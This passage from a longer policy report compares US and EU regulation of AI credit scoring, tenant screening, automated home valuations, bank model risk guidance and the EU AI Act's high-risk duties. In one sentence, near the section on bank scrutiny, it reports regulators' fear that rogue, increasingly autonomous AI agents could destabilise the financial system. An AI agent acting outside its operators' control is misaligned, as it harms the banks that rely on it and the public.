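Five more departments joined a wider version of the joint statement on 4 April 2024: Education, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Labor and HUD. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) kept the earlier version's definition, three sources and disclaimer, and added newer examples of each agency's work. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC signed neither version.

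The agencies appear never to have formally withdrawn the statement. It was not among the 67 documents that Vought withdrew, and the bureau's announcement of it was still online in early 2026. But the officials who signed it in 2023 have all left, and their successors have abandoned much of its approach. The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website on 27 January 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Attorney General Pam Bondi told Justice Department lawyers to rely less on disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*.

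Disparate impact matters here because skewed data and flawed assumptions usually produce unintended discrimination. Existing law still applies to AI, as it did in 2023, but since amending Regulation B in 2026, the bureau no longer reads ECOA as covering most of the harms the officials described.

### Tenant screening

The FTC and the CFPB also worked together on tenant screening, where both can enforce the FCRA. On 28 February 2023 they asked the public how background checks affect people's chances of renting a home. Their questions covered eviction records, criminal records, and the algorithms some screening companies use to turn a renter's file into a score or a recommendation.

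In October 2023 the CFPB and the FTC sued TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, and its tenant screening subsidiary. They alleged that the subsidiary had not followed reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, as the FCRA requires. Some reports listed the same eviction case more than once, gave the wrong outcome or included sealed records. The agencies also alleged that renters could not find out which outside vendors had supplied the records, which made it harder to correct an error at its source.

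The companies settled the tenant screening case for $15 million, with $11 million for consumers and a $4 million penalty. The same day, the CFPB announced a separate order requiring TransUnion to pay $8 million for failing to promptly place or remove security freezes on credit files. The $23 million sometimes given for the tenant screening case is the total of the two.

The case concerned bad records, and neither agency alleged that a scoring algorithm discriminated. The case still matters for algorithms because a score calculated from a duplicated eviction record will be wrong however good the formula is. The bureau's January 2024 advisory opinion on background checks dealt with several of the same faults. The withdrawal of that opinion in 2025 did not undo the settlement, since the agencies had based their case on the FCRA itself.

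The Justice Department dealt with discrimination separately. In January 2023, it told a federal court hearing a case renters had brought against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, that the Fair Housing Act applies to companies that use algorithms to screen tenants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million.

### The rule on automated home valuations

The most durable joint work concerned automated valuation models (AVMs), the software that estimates what a home is worth for a mortgage decision. An estimate that is too low can prevent a buyer from completing the purchase. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 and the lender will lend 90% of the price or the valuation, whichever is lower. With a valuation of $300,000, the buyer needs $30,000 in cash. With a valuation of $270,000, the loan falls to $243,000 and the buyer needs $57,000.

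In Dodd-Frank, Congress told six agencies to write quality-control standards for these models. They were the CFPB, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the NCUA and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. According to the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024), the standards had to be designed to:

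1. give users strong grounds to trust the estimates;
2. guard against tampering with the data;
3. try to prevent conflicts of interest;
4. require tests and reviews of random samples.

Congress also let the agencies add any other factor they thought appropriate, and they added compliance with nondiscrimination laws. They reasoned that a model leaves less room for individual prejudice than a human appraiser, but that a biased model could do widespread harm because it can value so many homes.

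Those laws already applied to AVMs. The fifth factor added a separate duty to have policies and controls aimed at complying with them, so a lender can break the rule by having no such controls, even if nobody has proved that its valuations discriminate.

The rule applies to mortgage originators and to secondary market issuers, which package mortgages into securities. It covers decisions about whether to grant or change a mortgage and on what terms, whether to waive an appraisal before a loan's possible sale, and how to structure and market new securities. Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025) points out that the rule covers a business loan if it is secured by the borrower's main home. The rule does not cover using a model only to monitor existing loans.

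Some of the roughly 50 commenters wanted the duty to fall on the companies that build the models, since lenders don't control how the models are made. The agencies replied that Congress had addressed the statute to originators and issuers, and that lenders could work with their vendors, as they do to comply with other rules. The agencies read the statute correctly, but their answer doesn't help a small lender whose vendor won't share its data. Other commenters suggested an independent body to test models, which the agencies thought could be useful but did not set up.

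The agencies also set no accuracy target, testing schedule or limit on disparities. Each institution chooses controls to suit its size and risks, so two lenders could check the same model quite differently and both comply.

The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, fifteen years after Congress asked for it, and appears to still be in force. FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) page listed it as final in mid-2026. Representative Andrew Clyde introduced a resolution in February 2025 to cancel the Federal Reserve's version, but it was still in committee in March 2026, according to congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker.

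The fifth factor may nonetheless come to require less, because it refers to whatever nondiscrimination laws apply. Regulation B no longer includes the effects test, so a valuation model with an unjustified disparate impact now falls mainly under the Fair Housing Act. HUD's proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would leave the courts to interpret that Act without HUD's regulations, so lenders would have less official guidance on what the fifth factor requires.

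Still, the rule has lasted much better than the joint statement. New officials could abandon the statement by not acting on it. To repeal the rule, each of the six agencies would normally have to propose changes to its own regulations and take public comments, and they would still have to set the standards Congress required on the first four factors. The nondiscrimination factor is easier to remove because the agencies chose to add it.

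### The banking regulators' own route

The six agencies referred lenders who wanted more detail on AVMs to existing guidance, much of it from the banking regulators. In March 2021, these regulators had already joined the CFPB in asking financial institutions how they used AI in areas such as fraud prevention and credit underwriting, and what controls they had, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). The agencies seem to have issued no joint AI guidance as a result.

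The banking regulators relied on 2011 guidance from the OCC and the Federal Reserve that covered models of every kind. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, whereas the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences generally.

Under the guidance, a bank following good practice generally starts by deciding how much a credit model matters, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. Experts independent enough to criticise the model then examine its design, assumptions and data, normally before the bank starts using it. Later the bank compares the model's predictions with results. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default and 9% defaulted, the bank may need to recalibrate or rebuild it.

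The regulators expect the new version to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

The regulators also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because these are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers a machine-learning credit score, but not an agent that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. That is a large omission for guidance published in 2026, although the regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls for such tools themselves.

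The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The guide had covered legal compliance as well as soundness. The OCC promised in the bulletin that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future", but the agencies had apparently not issued it by early December 2026.

Models bought from a vendor fall under the banking regulators' joint guidance on third-party risk, which they issued in June 2023 and followed with a guide for community banks in May 2024. Under the joint guidance, a bank is as responsible for work it outsources as for work it does itself. The 2026 model guidance adds that a bank should validate a vendor's model even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. This is sound advice, but the community bank in the earlier example may find it hard to follow.

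Regulators have remained interested in AI despite weaker guidance. Sexton (2026) reported in *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* that by June 2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI, including its use in lending. In October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The regulators feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could destabilise the financial system.

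### Sound banks and fair treatment

Much of what makes a model sound, such as accurate data and independent testing, protects both the bank and its borrowers. A bank that discriminates may also lose money to lawsuits and penalties. The six agencies gave this as one reason for adding nondiscrimination to the valuation rule.

A model can be financially sound and still treat people unfairly. An examiner checking for soundness would find little to object to in a credit model that predicts defaults well and makes money, even if a slightly less accurate model would approve many more Black applicants. The CFPB's examiners looked for such alternatives until the bureau stopped applying disparate impact.

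The banking regulators' method can also miss wrongful refusals, because a bank can compare predictions with results only for people to whom it lent. It can learn whether the people it refused would have repaid only from other sources, such as their records with other lenders. If a model wrongly rejects a whole group of good borrowers, the bank's losses may still be low. Those applicants depend on ECOA and on the reasons in their refusal notices, and the CFPB is responsible for examining both at the largest banks.

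## How the EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring differ

The CFPB applied existing lending law to new models and argued that technology deserved no special treatment. The European Commission, the EU executive that proposed the AI Act, instead argues on its *AI Act* page that existing law offers some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". The Act became law in 2024 and classifies AI credit scoring as high-risk.

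A high-risk system is legal, but the companies that make or use it have duties before and during its use. In July 2026, the EU moved the start of those duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

### Which credit models are high-risk

Annex III, point 5(b) of the Act lists as high-risk AI systems intended to assess a person's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). To count as an AI system under the Act, software must infer how to turn its inputs into outputs such as predictions. A machine-learning model clearly does this, but a scorecard whose points people set by hand may not.

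Article 6(3) contains a filter that exempts some systems on the list. A provider, the company that develops or markets a system, can use the filter if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result
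- prepares material for an assessment

The filter never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their finances or reliability. Credit scoring does this, so the filter is little use to a company selling a scoring model. It could still exempt a tool that sorts an applicant's payslips and bank statements into folders.

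A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that negotiators restored the registration duty in May 2026, during talks on simplifying the Act.

### What the draft guidelines include and leave out

The most detailed account of point 5(b) is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for them, and seems not to have issued a final version by early December.

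| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Producing a credit bureau score that others use for loans, housing or phone contracts | Yes |
| Assessing creditworthiness and setting the price in one integrated system | Yes |
| Setting the price in a separate system | No |
| Detecting forged documents or suspicious applications | No, if fraud detection is the main purpose |
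| Valuing a home or other collateral | No |
| Monitoring existing loans only for the bank's own risk control | No |
| Scoring people only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No |
| Scoring a company on its accounts | No |

The exclusion of pricing has some support in the text. Point 5(b) does not mention pricing, while the next item in Annex III, on life and health insurance, covers both risk assessment and pricing. But under this reading, a separate pricing model could lead a lender to charge one group of borrowers much more than another without counting as high-risk. In the US, ECOA covers the price of a loan as well as the decision to grant it.

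Lenders can't avoid the rules by splitting a scoring system into parts, because under the draft, components that together materially influence a decision count as one system. Having an employee approve each score doesn't change the classification either.

The exclusion of travel loans is harder to defend, because point 5(b) does not distinguish between types of loan. The European Commission bases the exclusion on the heading above that point, which refers to "essential private services", and on one of the Act's explanatory recitals. Someone refused a travel loan may suffer less than someone refused a mortgage, but a borrower who misses payments on either can end up in serious debt. The exclusion is narrow, though, because a model for general personal loans remains high-risk even if some customers spend the money on holidays.

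### Who has to do what

A bank that uses a vendor's model is the deployer, and the vendor is the provider. The bank also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on the vendor's high-risk system or substantially modifies it. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer.

Before launch, the provider must:

- manage the system's risks and test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance (Article 9)
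- check the data for errors, gaps and biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to reduce those biases (Article 10)
- document the design, the testing and any potentially discriminatory effects (Article 11)
- design the system so that it records events and a person can understand, override or stop it (Articles 12 and 14)
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions (Articles 13 and 15)
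- complete a conformity assessment, which means showing that the system meets these requirements (Article 43)

Credit scoring providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on disparities between groups, so providers choose the thresholds for their own tests. The CFPB's examiners likewise let each lender set its own benchmarks.

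The deployer has fewer duties. It must:

- follow the instructions and give trained staff the authority to oversee the system (Article 26)
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative (Article 26)
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it presents a serious enough risk (Article 26)
- tell applicants that it is using the system to help make a decision about them (Article 26)
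- assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it (Article 27)
- explain a decision to an affected person who asks (Article 86)

Unlike most private companies, lenders that score people must do the fundamental rights assessment. A bank must describe how and how often it will use the model, which groups it could affect, the specific risks to them, and what staff will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. The assessment makes the bank consider harm in advance but doesn't explicitly require it to compare approval rates between groups.

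The Act also reduces duplicate requirements for banks. A bank that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law automatically meets its duty to monitor the system and, if it is also the provider, most of the requirements for a quality management system.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to let deployers as well as providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The same safeguards apply as before, including limits on reuse and sharing. US lenders usually have to test for bias using estimates of race. A European lender may still lack the data, because the amendment doesn't require applicants to provide it.

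### Fines and supervisors

Under Article 99, authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the main provider duties or the deployer duties in Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The article doesn't apply this fine to breaches of the fundamental rights assessment duty or the duty to explain, so those penalties depend on national law.

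Under Article 74, a country's financial supervisors normally enforce the Act against banks when the AI is directly connected to the banks' financial services, although the government can choose another authority. This is efficient because the supervisors already know the banks, but, as with US banking regulators, there is a risk that they will put soundness before fair treatment. A software vendor that isn't a financial institution may answer to a different authority than the bank it supplies.

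### The move to December 2027

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the credit scoring duties were due to begin. The European Union said it postponed them mainly because technical standards were late and so were the national bodies needed to run the system.

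Under the Act, a company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, they published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. More delays could revive calls for another postponement.

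The duties also won't apply to every model in December 2027. A private lender can keep using a system that was on the market or in use before then, unless its design changes significantly. Credit models need regular updates, but it isn't clear when retraining one on new data counts as a significant design change. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch new models before the deadline and avoid redesigning them afterwards.

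The amendments didn't postpone Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Credit applicants probably can't use this right before then.

### EU law that already covers automated refusals

European lenders faced rules on automated credit decisions well before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. A company can make such a decision only in limited cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

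In December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court rejected the credit bureaus' argument that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. Without that ruling, a refused applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bureau would not have counted as making a decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

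In February 2025, the court ruled on the right to an explanation in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might help. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

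The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds rules for most consumer loans up to €100,000. Mortgages fall under a separate directive. A lender must tell a refused applicant if it assessed them automatically, and the applicant can ask for an explanation and a review by a person. The directive also bars lenders from assessing creditworthiness using data from social networks or sensitive data such as health information. US law relies more on disclosure and bans on discrimination than on limiting which data a lender may consider.

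### One refused loan under both systems

Suppose a woman applies to a large bank for a personal loan of 10,000 dollars or euros. The bank uses a vendor's machine-learning model, which rejects her application mainly because of a gap in her employment, when she was caring for a child. The model treats such gaps the same way for everyone, but they are more common among women.

| | US, December 2026 | EU, December 2026 | EU, new systems from 2 December 2027 |
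|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Bank must make sure it can give accurate reasons; regulators expect it to validate the model | Bank must assess data protection risks | Vendor must also test, document and register the model; bank must also assess effects on fundamental rights |
| What she learns | The main reasons, or how to get them | That the bank refused her after an automated assessment; an explanation and human review if she asks | Also that the bank used a high-risk AI system |
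| Who must look for discrimination | No one has a clear federal duty to test for unintended effects | Bank must obey equality law, but has no specific duty to test the model | Vendor must check its data for bias; bank must identify risks to affected groups |
| Who can be penalised | Bank, and in some cases the vendor | Bank, and a credit bureau if its score effectively decides | Bank and vendor, each for its own duties |
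| If nobody complains | CFPB examiners may find the problem, but they now do fewer examinations | Data protection or financial authorities may investigate | Bank and vendor must monitor the model; the authority has the bank's assessment |

An American applicant's adverse action notice must state the reason for the decision, such as an employment gap, or tell her how to get it. A European applicant has to request an explanation, but she can also ask a person to reconsider the decision, a right ECOA doesn't guarantee.

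Neither applicant is likely to discover that the model refuses women more often, since each sees only her own result. In the US, the disparity matters less to the bank now that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to services, so the bank would need an objective justification for penalising the gap.

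From December 2027, a vendor should look for this problem before selling a new model. Whether it finds the problem depends on how well it tests, and even a vendor that checks its data carefully could decide that the employment gap is a legitimate predictor. The Act doesn't require vendors to adopt a less discriminatory alternative of the kind US examiners used to look for.

The rules differ most in what they require of the vendor. In the US, the bank bears most of the responsibility. Under the AI Act, the vendor must give the bank instructions that describe the model's accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. These instructions would help a small bank that can't test the model thoroughly itself.

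### Rules before use and enforcement after harm

Both the EU and the US regulate credit scoring before and after a system's launch, so the common contrast between EU rules before launch and US enforcement after harm is only partly right. In the US, model validation and the duty to give accurate reasons both apply before launch, and examiners don't have to wait for a complaint. In the EU, both court rulings began with people who had already been refused, and companies mostly carry out the AI Act's pre-launch checks on themselves.

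The EU and US rules differ in how much evidence a company must create when no one is investigating it. The AI Act requires a vendor to produce test results and documentation for every new scoring model and keep the documentation for ten years. In the US, this depends more on the type of lender. An online company that makes personal loans may have no regular federal examiner, but under the AI Act its vendor would have the same duties as a bank's vendor.

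The best argument for the EU design is that applicants can't see patterns of discrimination, so complaints will miss many of them. A regulator that investigates later needs records from when the company built the model. The Act also imposes duties on the vendor, which can fix a fault for all its customers at once.

The US approach is faster and simpler. The CFPB could apply ECOA to AI in 2022 without a new statute, a definition of AI or a set of technical standards, and the duty to give reasons covered old models as well as new ones. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its credit scoring duties will begin more than six years later. An American applicant can also sue under ECOA. The AI Act itself gives a refused applicant only a right to complain to an authority, although the GDPR allows claims for compensation.

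The EU's duties should be harder for a new government to remove. Russell Vought withdrew the bureau's AI guidance with a single notice, while the EU needed its Parliament and Council to agree even to a delay. They still agreed quickly, with the Council settling its negotiating position on 13 March 2026 and approving the final law on 29 June.

### Colorado's rules

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions about people, including lending, but postponed it before it took effect. By early December 2026 the state's Department of Law had adopted rules that define consumer financial or lending services to include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

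Lenders in Colorado therefore have to consider automated decisions about existing accounts as well as new applications. ECOA already covers servicing and collection, but the EU's draft guidelines concentrate on access to credit and leave out systems that only monitor existing loans for a bank's own risk control. Colorado's rules also specify when a company can decline a consumer's request for human review. This protection is closer to the EU's consumer credit directive than to the CFPB's circulars.
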